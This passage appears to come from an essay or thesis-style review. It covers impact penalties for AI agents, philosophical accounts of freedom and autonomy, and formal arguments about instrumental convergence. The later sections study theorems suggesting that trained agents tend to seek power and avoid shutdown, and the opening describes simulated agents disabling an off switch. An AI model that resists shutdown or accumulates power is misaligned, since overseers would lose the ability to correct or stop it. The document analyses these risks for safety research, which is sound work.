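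Unlike relative reachability, this formula penalizes gains as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch improves the agent's prospects for nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Turner confirmed this in a small simulated world, where an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch and one penalized for all changes left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the baseline in which the agent never acts.

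Turner tested the method in five such worlds. In one, the agent had to leave the switch alone. In the others, it had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The full method succeeded in all five, but versions with other baselines failed at least one. The original form of relative reachability failed two, although Turner expects it would pass all five with the full method's baseline and a penalty on gains. The results are therefore better evidence about these two choices than about whether to count states or goals.

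The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. According to Turner, this works because the same damage tends to interfere with many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary ones will often protect the ones people care about.

The thesis also tests the method in SafeLife, a much larger game with billions of states, based on the spreading cell patterns of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, while green patterns that its reward didn't mention were easy to destroy. This time the penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from the agent's random early exploration. Turner compared the results with those of a similar agent that had no penalty:

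| Task | Damage to green patterns, relative to no penalty | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells spread at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. Agents trained with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting layout, did less damage in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the layout changed by itself, they usually earned no reward. Under attainable utility preservation, too strong a penalty made the agent stop moving. Turner also evaluated the agents mainly on the levels they had trained on, and damage tended to increase with the number of training levels.

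The future-tasks method makes the reason for keeping options open explicit by rewarding the agent now for how well it could do a task it may receive later. Turner's thesis describes a similar problem as a game between a person and an AI that learns its real objective only after it has begun to act. The AI does best by maximising its average performance over the objectives it might receive.

Suppose a robot can earn 5 by taking a shortcut that ruins a staircase, or 4 by going around. It will then get a task worth 8, which has a one in four chance of requiring the stairs. The shortcut is worth 5 + ¾ × 8 = 11 on average and going around is worth 4 + 8 = 12, so the robot should go around. If the chance were only one in twenty, the shortcut would be worth 12.6 and the robot should take it. The economic models of flexibility use the same reasoning and need the same information about what someone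 may want later.

A future-tasks agent can also have a reason to take the sushi. If a later task might involve that dish, the agent does better when the customer doesn't eat it. The designer can prevent this by giving credit only for tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had done nothing, which again makes the result depend on a baseline.

### What these methods miss

None of these methods can keep an agent out of a trap it hasn't yet learned about. Krakovna and colleagues' program initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, and updates this as the agent moves around. At first, a step into a trap incurs almost no penalty, because the program has no record of the options that step removes. Krakovna's agents began by acting completely at random, and Turner's also explored at random before the penalty took effect. Both learned which actions were irreversible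 by taking them, in simulations that the researchers could restart.

These penalties are therefore evidence about how an agent behaves after training, not about whether it explores safely. Turner accepts this limit and suggests combining the penalty with methods that prevent disasters during training. Moldovan and Abbeel's method is one such method. It lets the agent learn about places before it visits them. For instance, a rover that has measured one slope can become more cautious about others that look similar. But its beliefs must at least allow for the danger. If it assigns no probability to quicksand, it will overestimate its chance of getting home.

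Some harm is serious but reversible. If a robot blocks a doorway for an hour and then moves, every state may be as reachable as before, even if somebody needed to get out during that hour. The simplest version of relative reachability gives this no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' discounted version multiplies reachability by a factor such as 0.99 for each step needed. If a state that was one step away is now eleven steps away, its reachability drops from 0.99 to about 0.90. This penalizes delay, but a delay that hurts someone gets no larger penalty than a harmless one of the same length.

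The natural reply is to give more weight to the states or goals that matter, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback. This could work well, but it gives up part of the original appeal, which was to avoid damage without having to define it.

Penalizing gains discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, but it also discourages improvements, such as clearing a blocked road to make many places easier to reach. A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, but only for improvements that somebody thought to include in the task.

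The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car carrying coffee on a winding road. At every moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so an agent driving the car gets no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that works only for driving. For an agent exploring somewhere new, nobody may yet know what the safe default is.

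## Do more reachable states make an agent more autonomous?

Before anyone had defined empowerment, economists and philosophers asked the similar question of how much freedom a person has when choosing one option from a given set. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen separated the value this freedom has in itself from its usefulness for getting other things. The economic case for flexibility is about usefulness, since people who aren't sure what they will want have a reason to keep options open. That doesn't show how free those options make them, let alone how autonomous.

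### A theorem that leads to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer:

1. Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

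They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three. Under that ranking, a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets of equal size offer the same amount.

A menu example shows why. By the first axiom, steak alone offers the same amount of freedom as fish alone. If soup is added to both, then by the third axiom soup and steak offer the same amount as soup and fish. Soup alone also offers the same amount as salad alone, so if steak is added to both, soup and steak offer the same amount as salad and steak. Soup and fish therefore offer the same amount as salad and steak, although the two menus have no dish in common. The same steps work for menus of three or more dishes. Larger menus also offer more freedom than smaller ones. By the second axiom, soup and fish offer more than soup alone, so by the third, soup, fish and steak offer more than soup and steak.

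In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of this count, so it ranks sets of end-states in the same order. Pattanaik and Xu didn't see their theorem as a justification for such measures of freedom, though it might look like one. They called counting a "naive" principle, and their result shows that anyone who agrees has to give up one of three plausible-looking axioms.

### Which axiom should go?

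Sen rejected the first axiom. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this field, quote his example of a man who may only walk home from the office in one case and may only hop home on one leg in the other. The man would much rather walk, and Sen thought it absurd to call him equally free in both cases. Sen objected to the second axiom on similar grounds, arguing that if the man can already walk, permission to hop adds nothing to his freedom.

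In 1982, Jones and Sugden tried to repair the count by leaving out options that nobody would want. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding an option should increase freedom if the option is significant and make no difference otherwise.

As Barberà and colleagues explain, these two rules contradict the first axiom if every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Walking is a significant addition to hopping, so having both options must offer more freedom than hopping alone. Hopping is an insignificant addition to walking, so having both must offer the same freedom as walking alone. Walking alone would then offer more freedom than hopping alone, which the first axiom rules out.

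Sugden came to doubt the rule about significant options. Suppose somebody has to choose between three careers, none of them obviously better than the others, so the choice takes a lot of thought. Adding a fourth career that is plainly better than all three leaves the person better off, but with much less to think about. The fourth career adds to the person's freedom if freedom matters because it gives people good things, but it may reduce that freedom if, as John Stuart Mill thought, freedom matters because choosing develops a person's judgement.

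A different objection, about similar options, counts against the third axiom. A traveller who can only take a blue bus has as little choice as one who can only take a ferry. If both can also take a red bus, the second traveller seems to have gained more choice, since a bus and a ferry differ more than two buses do.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a way to measure this in their theory of diversity (2002). They give a weight to each feature an option might have, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of all the features that at least one of its options has. If the workshop's 16 end-states are 16 places at the same bench, we might give the activity a weight of 1 and each exact place a weight of 0.01, for a total of 1.16. If the study's four end-states are reading, writing, sleeping and playing the piano, the same weights give it a much higher total of 4.04. But if each exact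 place also has a weight of 1, the workshop gets 17 and the study only 8. The method is sensible, but the result depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

Ian Carter defends a measure closer to counting in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He separates how free people are overall from how valuable their particular freedoms are. On this view, the man who can only walk is better off than the man who can only hop, but he isn't freer. Carter also argues that freedom has value independent of the particular things it lets people do. He measures the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person, so describing the same actions more finely doesn't increase the total.

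This answers Sen consistently, but it makes Carter's measure less useful as a proxy for autonomy. Casting a vote takes less space and time than walking around the block. Carter can say that the vote is a more valuable freedom, though not a larger one. But judging how much say people have over their own lives requires knowing about those valuable freedoms, and the overall quantity of freedom leaves that out.

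Ordinary usage fits Carter's view more often than Sen's. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare pairs of health insurance plans. Each plan gave access to one to three hospitals, which were rated for staff and comfort. For each pair, participants said which plan gave more freedom of choice and which was better overall.

| First plan compared with second plan | First gives more freedom | First is better overall |
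|---|---|---|
| One good hospital, against one clearly worse | 42% | 87% |
| Two hospitals plus a similar third, against the two | 73% | 52% |
| Two hospitals plus a different kind of third, against the two | 75% | 60% |
| Two hospitals plus a very bad third, against the two | 55% | 25% |
| Three poor hospitals, against one much better | 69% | 16% |

The researchers classified 68% of people as judging freedom by some version of counting, but only 16% as judging the plans' overall worth that way. When each plan had one hospital and one of these was clearly worse, 55% said that both plans gave the same freedom, as the first axiom requires, while 42% agreed with Sen. The hospitals' similarity hardly mattered, although two hospitals with nearly the same ratings are still different places, perhaps in different towns.

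A survey can't show which axiom is right, but this one does show that mathematicians aren't the only people who judge freedom by counting options. Ferreira and colleagues didn't ask about autonomy, though, and people didn't always prefer the plan they thought gave more freedom. When one plan had three hospitals and the other had one better hospital, most people said the larger plan gave more freedom, but most also said the smaller plan was better overall.

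### Three light switches

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem applies to an existing list of options, but much of the difficulty with reachable states is drawing up that list.

In the hall example, the study has 4 end-states, or 2 bits, and the workshop has 16, or 4 bits. Suppose the study also has three light switches, which the original description left out, and the agent can set them however it likes before it settles in one of the four places. Each switch doubles the number of end-states, so the study now has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, or 5 bits, and an agent that maximises its options goes there instead of to the workshop. The agent's choice changes only because the description now includes the switches. The room and everything the agent can do in it are the same as before.

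Klyubin and colleagues count whatever the agent's sensors can tell apart, but that doesn't help here because the agent can see the lights. Adding three switches to the workshop would put it ahead again, with 128 end-states. Somebody could then add the study's window blinds, so the ranking would still depend on which room had the more detailed description.

Measuring options instead of counting them has the same problem. Pattanaik and Xu later considered ranking sets by their volume where options vary continuously. Suppose one shop sells square tiles in every size up to 5 centimetres along the side, and another sells every size from 5 to 9. The first shop has the wider range by side length (5 centimetres against 4), but the second has the wider range by area (56 square centimetres against 25), so the ranking depends on how we measure the same tiles.

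Engineers deal with this by choosing the variables themselves. Ji and colleagues scored their Crafter agents only on inventory, so only changes to inventory earned a reward, but the agents could still see everything else and use it to decide what to do. That works well for training a particular agent, but two researchers who choose different variables can't compare their agents' scores in bits.

A poor description can even make an agent appear to have choices it doesn't have. Suppose a timer turns a lamp on and off. If a modeller mistakes the timer's setting for the agent's action, the agent will appear to control the lamp. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) calculated the agent's empowerment in a similar case in a small simulated world. The result was 1 bit when an outside schedule was treated as the agent's choice and 0 when it was treated correctly.

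In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agency in general. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach it. They argue that checking any of these four conditions first requires a choice that the facts don't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

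The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, it makes sense to treat the stick as part of the person for some activities and as part of the surroundings for others. Whether something is the source of its own action depends on which causes the model includes. Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which ones are meaningful. A fixed rule that gives a different action for each situation is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

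Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument concerns whether a system is an agent, while the light switches concern how many options an agent has. But moving the boundary between an agent and its surroundings also changes which results count as the agent's effects. If a robot's arm belongs to the surroundings, every position of the arm counts as something the robot can bring about, whereas if the arm is part of the robot, only its effects on other things count.

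A count of reachable states can be useful even though it depends on how the states are described. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but drivers readily agree to measure it relative to the road. There is no equally obvious way to describe states, so anyone who uses them to compare two agents' autonomy should fix the description before counting, as they should the time horizon, because the count depends on both.

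### An adequate range of options

Even a perfect description would not settle whether an agent governs itself, that is, directs itself by its own values. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) includes two well-known examples of people whose options keep them from living autonomously.

The first is a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but he can only decide things like whether to eat now or a little later, whether to sleep now or a little later, and whether to scratch his left ear. The second is a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, so she never has a chance to think about anything else.

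Three yes-or-no decisions give the man 8 combinations, or 3 bits, which is already more than the original study. If he could also choose whether to mark each of 20 places on the wall of the pit, he would have another 20 bits. By that measure he would have far more options than anyone in the hall, but he would have no more control over his life than before.

The woman is a harder case for critics of counting, because a count over a long horizon partly captures what is wrong with her situation. Suppose she has 16 paths to choose from, and 15 of them end in the same absorbing state, where the animal catches her. She then has only two distinguishable outcomes, or 1 bit. But if she could survive on 8 of the paths, she would have 9 outcomes, or about 3.2 bits, and she would still spend every waking hour running. The count leaves out that all her options serve the same purpose, which the animal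 has forced on her.

Raz concluded that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, which should include choices with lasting consequences as well as small everyday ones. The options should also differ from one another. Hundreds of identical houses in the same kind of place offer less of a choice than a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. Raz therefore agrees with the critics of the third axiom that variety matters more than number.

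Adequacy is also a threshold. A person who can enter only one occupation gains a lot of autonomy when a few different ones open up, but someone who already has two hundred to choose from gains very little from one more. So the number of options may be a fairly good measure of autonomy among people who have very few, such as prisoners, and a very poor one among people who have plenty.

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argued that additional choices can make a person worse off. Deciding takes time and information, and it causes worry. Having a choice also makes people responsible for what they decide. Once a prenatal test is available, for example, parents may have to justify not taking it. Others can also pressure someone to take an option once it exists. Refusing the option doesn't restore the earlier situation, because the person has now refused it.

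These burdens don't necessarily reduce autonomy, since a tiring choice can still be one's own. Pressure is more serious, because a new option can let other people direct someone they couldn't direct before. For example, a shop assistant who can't open the safe is of no use to a robber. If the manager gives the assistant the combination, the assistant can reach more states, but a robber can now demand that the assistant open the safe.

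### Closing options on purpose

People also close their own options. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin used this story to show that autonomy differs from liberty. Odysseus gives up liberty to act on the desires he endorses rather than the ones he knows the song will give him.

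Ordinary people also sometimes prefer to have fewer options. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2018 laboratory experiment by Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to have a tempting option taken away.

Odysseus isn't a decisive counterexample to counting reachable states, though. The ropes remove nearly all his options for a few minutes but preserve his options over the following days, because he would die without the ropes. An agent that maximised its reachable states over a long enough horizon would also ask to be tied up, and its reasons wouldn't depend on which desires it endorses.

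Permanent commitments are a better test. Suppose a woman thinks for years about joining a religious order, then gives away her property and takes a vow for life. She now has fewer options over any time horizon. But if she decided from her own considered values, it would be strange to say that she lost her autonomy by deciding, because she was exercising it. Some philosophers would add that she must remain able to leave if her values change. That is a reasonable condition, but she could keep that one option without the thousands of others she gave up.

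Most commitments don't physically remove any options. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is about what an intention adds to a desire. Someone who intends to take the morning train to Glasgow can still stay in bed, so the number of reachable states is the same before and after she decides. But she stops considering a dentist's appointment for that morning and starts thinking about how to get to the station. Bratman argues that people need intentions because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An intention should therefore stay in place unless the person has a good reason to reconsider it.

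An agent that reopened every question at every step would keep all its options but have trouble finishing long projects. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Barberà and colleagues quote, thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan. A person with such a plan may have the same reachable states as a person who drifts.

### Values from someone else

An agent can also have every option open to it and lack values of its own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because of values she has developed over her life. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things and works less. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers to give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. The next morning, Beth gladly works as hard as Ann.

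Beth has the same abilities as before and can reach the same states. According to Mele, she still isn't autonomous in the way Ann is, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to form and revise her values. Harry Frankfurt held that autonomy depends instead on whether people identify with their desires, however they came to have them. Neither a person's history nor their endorsement of a desire adds to the number of states they can reach, so counting those states leaves out both.

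Self-government requires an agent to change its values for reasons it can recognise as its own. A count of reachable states doesn't capture this, even if the description of each state includes the agent's values. On such a count, an agent that could adopt any of eight sets of values would have 3 more bits than one with fixed values, which fits Totschnig's view that an agent with an unchangeable goal can't be fully autonomous. But a machine with a dial for selecting among the eight sets would get the same 3 bits, even if it turned the dial at random. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) similarly observes that debates about free will mostly concern the inner processes behind authentic behaviour, though its own account starts from the factors that restrict an agent.

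### Controlling the world and learning from it

If self-government involves responding to reasons, then a self-governing agent has to let the world influence it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines this influence mathematically as plasticity, the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. Empowerment measures the flow in the other direction, from the agent's actions to its observations.

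Both use directed information, which for two sequences X and Y is

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, this adds the information that X so far gives about the next item of Y, beyond what the earlier items of Y already gave. With actions as X and observations as Y, the formula measures control. With observations as X and actions as Y, it measures plasticity. (When the observation comes after the action, the sum uses only earlier observations.)

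An agent and its environment are symmetrical in this mathematics because each receives signals from the other and sends signals back. An agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment over it. When Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's actions, so his plasticity equals her empowerment over him. If she has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets for him to respond to.

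Abel and colleagues also prove that the sum of an agent's control and plasticity over the same period can't exceed a fixed limit. If an agent and its environment exchange signals ten times, with two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is 10 bits. An agent that randomly moves a lever has 10 bits of control and no plasticity if the lever fully determines whether a light is on. If the lever does nothing and the agent moves it to copy a randomly flashing light, the agent has nearly 10 bits of plasticity and no control.

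Their illustration is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever has no effect and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The lever has more influence in each room further to the right, and in the last room it controls the light completely. A mouse that wants control goes right, so it will never find out if the coin gradually becomes biased towards one side.

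This trade-off limits the influence that a particular agent actually has, not the options it could use. An agent in the workshop can have 16 end-states open to it and still take advice about which to choose. It can also learn in the morning and act in the afternoon, since the limit applies only within the same stretch of time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that having many options makes an agent less open to learning. The mouse example shows only that an agent seeking nothing but control may avoid places where it would learn something.

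Plasticity can't fill the gap that empowerment leaves, either. In a fully predictable environment, an agent's plasticity is always zero by this definition, because nothing it observes could have been different. Reading a book whose text is fixed would involve no plasticity, even if the book changed the reader's life. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or internal state instead, which could avoid this result for an agent with limited memory. But that still wouldn't distinguish Beth's brainwashing from good teaching. Her brainwashers influenced her a great deal, and a teacher who persuaded her with good arguments might influence her by the same number of bits.

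### Independence, control and self-government

The answer to the question in the heading therefore depends on what "autonomous" means.

If "autonomous" means independent of outside instruction, the number of reachable states is a poor measure of autonomy. A robot in the workshop has 16 end-states whether its own program chooses between them or a person does so by remote control. Autonomy requires some options, because an agent with only one reachable state has nothing to decide, but having more options doesn't mean that the agent itself chooses between them.

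The count also doesn't identify who or what removed the missing options. Suppose a person in the hall can reach only 5 of the 21 end-states because the workshop door is shut. A storm may have blocked it, or a guard may have locked it. Barberà and colleagues describe Martin van Hees's comparison of rules for measuring freedom from interference by other people. One rule counts the remaining options, which gives 5 in both cases. Another counts the feasible options that somebody has forbidden, which gives 0 for the storm and 16 for the guard. A third takes the permitted share of feasible options, which gives 100% for the storm and 24% for the guard. Only the last two rules reflect the guard's interference.

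Counting reachable states works best as a measure of control over one's surroundings. When a prisoner leaves a cell, or someone who was snowed in clears the door, the person gains control, and the number of reachable states rises under almost any sensible description. Empowerment improves on the plain count by leaving out results that depend on luck. Neither measure reflects how much the results matter, and both depend on what other people do. If two people each have a clear path to the only chair in a room, either can sit in it if the other stays away, but they can't both sit down. Adding up their options separately would overstate what they can do together. Barberà and colleagues credit the economist Kaushik Basu with pointing out this difficulty, and knew of no published work that had solved it.

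The count captures one necessary condition for self-government, which is that a person needs enough options to have a life to direct. It can get even this condition wrong, as it does for the man in the pit, because it counts 20 marks on a wall as 20 bits. Above that minimum, a person's options and their self-government can change independently. For example, someone can lose most of their options by taking a vow and still govern themselves, while brainwashing can destroy their self-government without removing any options.

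## Would AI systems with other goals seek power by keeping their options open?

Few people plan to build an AI whose only aim is to have options. The more common worry is that systems with ordinary goals, such as curing a disease or running a warehouse, would keep their options open because doing so helps with those goals. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, comes mainly from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom listed five means that would help with almost any goal: surviving, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, which arguably covers most of the list.

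Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that power would be useful to an agent that had it, and that the agent is likely to pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help with his own aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. So a proof that options are useful doesn't show that an agent will seek them. That also depends on what the agent would have to give up to get them and what else it could do.

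### What POWER measures

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove something about behaviour. It models a world with finitely many states and an agent that always follows the best policy for its reward function, and studies what the best policies tend to have in common across different reward functions.

A visit distribution describes an option by how much time the agent will spend in each state under a given policy, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent in the hall of three rooms enters the workshop and then settles at one of its end-states. It spends 1 unit of time in the hall, 0.9 in the workshop, and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 at the end-state. The value of the policy is the sum of these times, each multiplied by the reward for its state. The agent has 21 possible visit distributions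 from the hall, 16 from the workshop and only one from the cell.

Let V*(s, γ) be the most an agent can earn from state s under a reward function R. POWER averages this over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the researcher's chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the total over time into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

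Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1, taken as a limit) and rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, as in the earlier model of an agent that knows nothing about its future goals. The agent stays at its end-state forever, so only that state's reward matters. Each room's POWER is then the average reward of its best end-state, which is again 1/2 for the cell, 4/5 for the study and 16/17 for the workshop.

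So POWER averages the value an agent could attain rather than counting states. If the workshop had 32 end-states instead of 16, its empowerment would rise by one bit, but its POWER would rise only from 0.94 to 0.97. Two states can also differ in POWER even if the agent can reach the same number of states from each. Turner and colleagues compare two regions of two states each. In one region, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the other, it can stay in the first state but must leave the second after each visit, so it can be there only every other step. Without discounting, POWER is about 0.67 in the first region and 0.58 in the second.

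POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal considered is to sit in the cell, the cell has the most POWER. The formula also assumes the agent can find the best policy. Some policy would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows, so an agent's POWER can rise as it learns.

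### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and rearrange its values among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many rearrangements satisfy the claim as satisfy its opposite.

For example, suppose the 21 end-states in the hall have 21 different rewards. Without discounting, the agent goes to the end-state with the highest reward. If we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, the highest one is in the workshop 76% of the time, in the study 19% and in the cell 5%, the same as for the single prize earlier. These percentages don't depend on what the 21 numbers are.

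The proofs work by swapping states. If we swap the study with the workshop, and the study's four end-states with any four of the workshop's, everything the agent could do in the study has a counterpart in the workshop, and 12 of the workshop's end-states are left over. Turner and colleagues then say that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. The same swap turns any reward function that favours the study, such as one that rewards only playing the piano there, into one that favours the workshop. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the workshop as favour the study.

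This reasoning leads to two theorems:

1. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions.
2. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way, the first action is optimal at least as often for most such distributions.

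Both hold for any discount factor, but the tendency can vary in size. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer the workshop, so each of the three doors is best equally often.

Turner and colleagues also prove that agents that don't discount future rewards tend to end up in the larger of two sets of final states. Permanent shutdown is a single final state, so these agents usually end up in one of the many others instead. In Pac-Man, a ghost can catch the player and end the game, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

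The best action doesn't always lead to more POWER. Suppose a traveller can go to a village or straight to a crossroads that leads to two towns. From the village, the traveller can stay or continue to the crossroads. The village has more POWER than the crossroads (3/4 against 2/3) because it leaves three final destinations open instead of two. But for two travellers in three, one of the towns is the best destination, and going through the village is a detour. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same numbers.

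### Agents that don't choose the best policy

Real AI systems rarely find the best policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents can tend to seek power without finding it. The tendency depends on whether an agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

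A simple example is a Pac-Man game with three endings: the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death best and four make a fruit best. When death is best, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes that fruit best instead, so each order that favours death corresponds to two that favour survival.

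More generally, suppose each setting that makes an agent choose outcome A can be rearranged into n different settings that make it choose something in set B, and no two of the original settings produce the same rearranged one. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the hall example, the workshop contains 16 copies of the cell's single end-state, so at least 16 times as many settings lead to the workshop as to the cell.

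This holds for agents that usually pick better outcomes but sometimes make mistakes, that accept anything good enough, or that take the best of a few random draws. It also holds for an agent that always picks the *worst* outcome, and a similar tendency appears in one that ignores its goal and picks an ending at random. The theorem is very general because it assumes so little about motivation. An agent that picks at random usually survives Pac-Man because most endings involve survival, not because staying alive helps it achieve anything.

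An agent isn't retargetable if it always does the same thing or is too incompetent to reach the alternatives. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning program called DQN couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it elsewhere. A program that explores well enough to reach a sword in another room will stay for a nearby key if the key is worth more, and leave if the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents, and speculate that such agents would eventually tend to seek power in the real world.

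They also caution that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and they note that an AI may preserve itself for purposes its designers share. Citing another work by Turner from the same year, they add that reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal. If so, a theorem about most reward functions doesn't directly apply to a trained system.

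### Goals that training leaves open

Training an AI rules out many goals, so its goals aren't chosen at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the tendency to avoid shutdown remains when goals are limited in this way.

They consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its goal could have been to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

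Suppose an agent enters a situation it never met in training and can either shut down or carry on. Its training didn't determine the rewards of the states it can reach from there, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training data. If a goal makes shutdown the best option, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. The agent now prefers to carry on, because it can collect that state's reward repeatedly but the shutdown reward only once. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

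If we add a shutdown button to the hall, we can use any of the 21 end-states for the swap, because the agent can stay there. With a discount factor above 0.5, the agent would not press the button under at least 21 in 22 goals, or about 95%.

For this result, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that loses something at every step may prefer to stop.

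The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is the hardest to defend. In unfamiliar levels, the CoinRun agent continued a simple but wrong pattern that had worked before, rather than assigning those levels random values. The theorem shows that training can leave many goals open, but which of them an agent acquires depends on how it generalises.

### Do rearranged goals tell us about a real agent?

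Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this style of argument because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If blackmail and murder are also options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

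The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts that this would be true of an AI that is good at learning values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training. He points out that language models already have considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. But an answer to a hypothetical question is only weak evidence of how a language model would behave when it can act.

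Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the closest thing to a reply. An agent that behaves well in training could pursue many different goals in new situations, so a developer can't infer from its good behaviour that it has the intended goal. This supports caution before deploying an AI. But the theorem doesn't show that 95% of trained agents would avoid shutdown, because it assumes the even spread of goals that Thorstad disputes.

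Thorstad's Dreamland case raises a different problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed region where the agent can move freely between many states but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' second theorem then implies that most reward functions should lead the agent into Dreamland.

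The same thing happens if we add 100 harmless end-states to the cell:

| Room | End-states before and after | POWER before and after | How often the room is best, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1, then 101 | 0.50, then 0.99 | 5%, then 83% |
| Study | 4, then 4 | 0.80, then 0.80 | 19%, then 3% |
| Workshop | 16, then 16 | 0.94, then 0.94 | 76%, then 13% |

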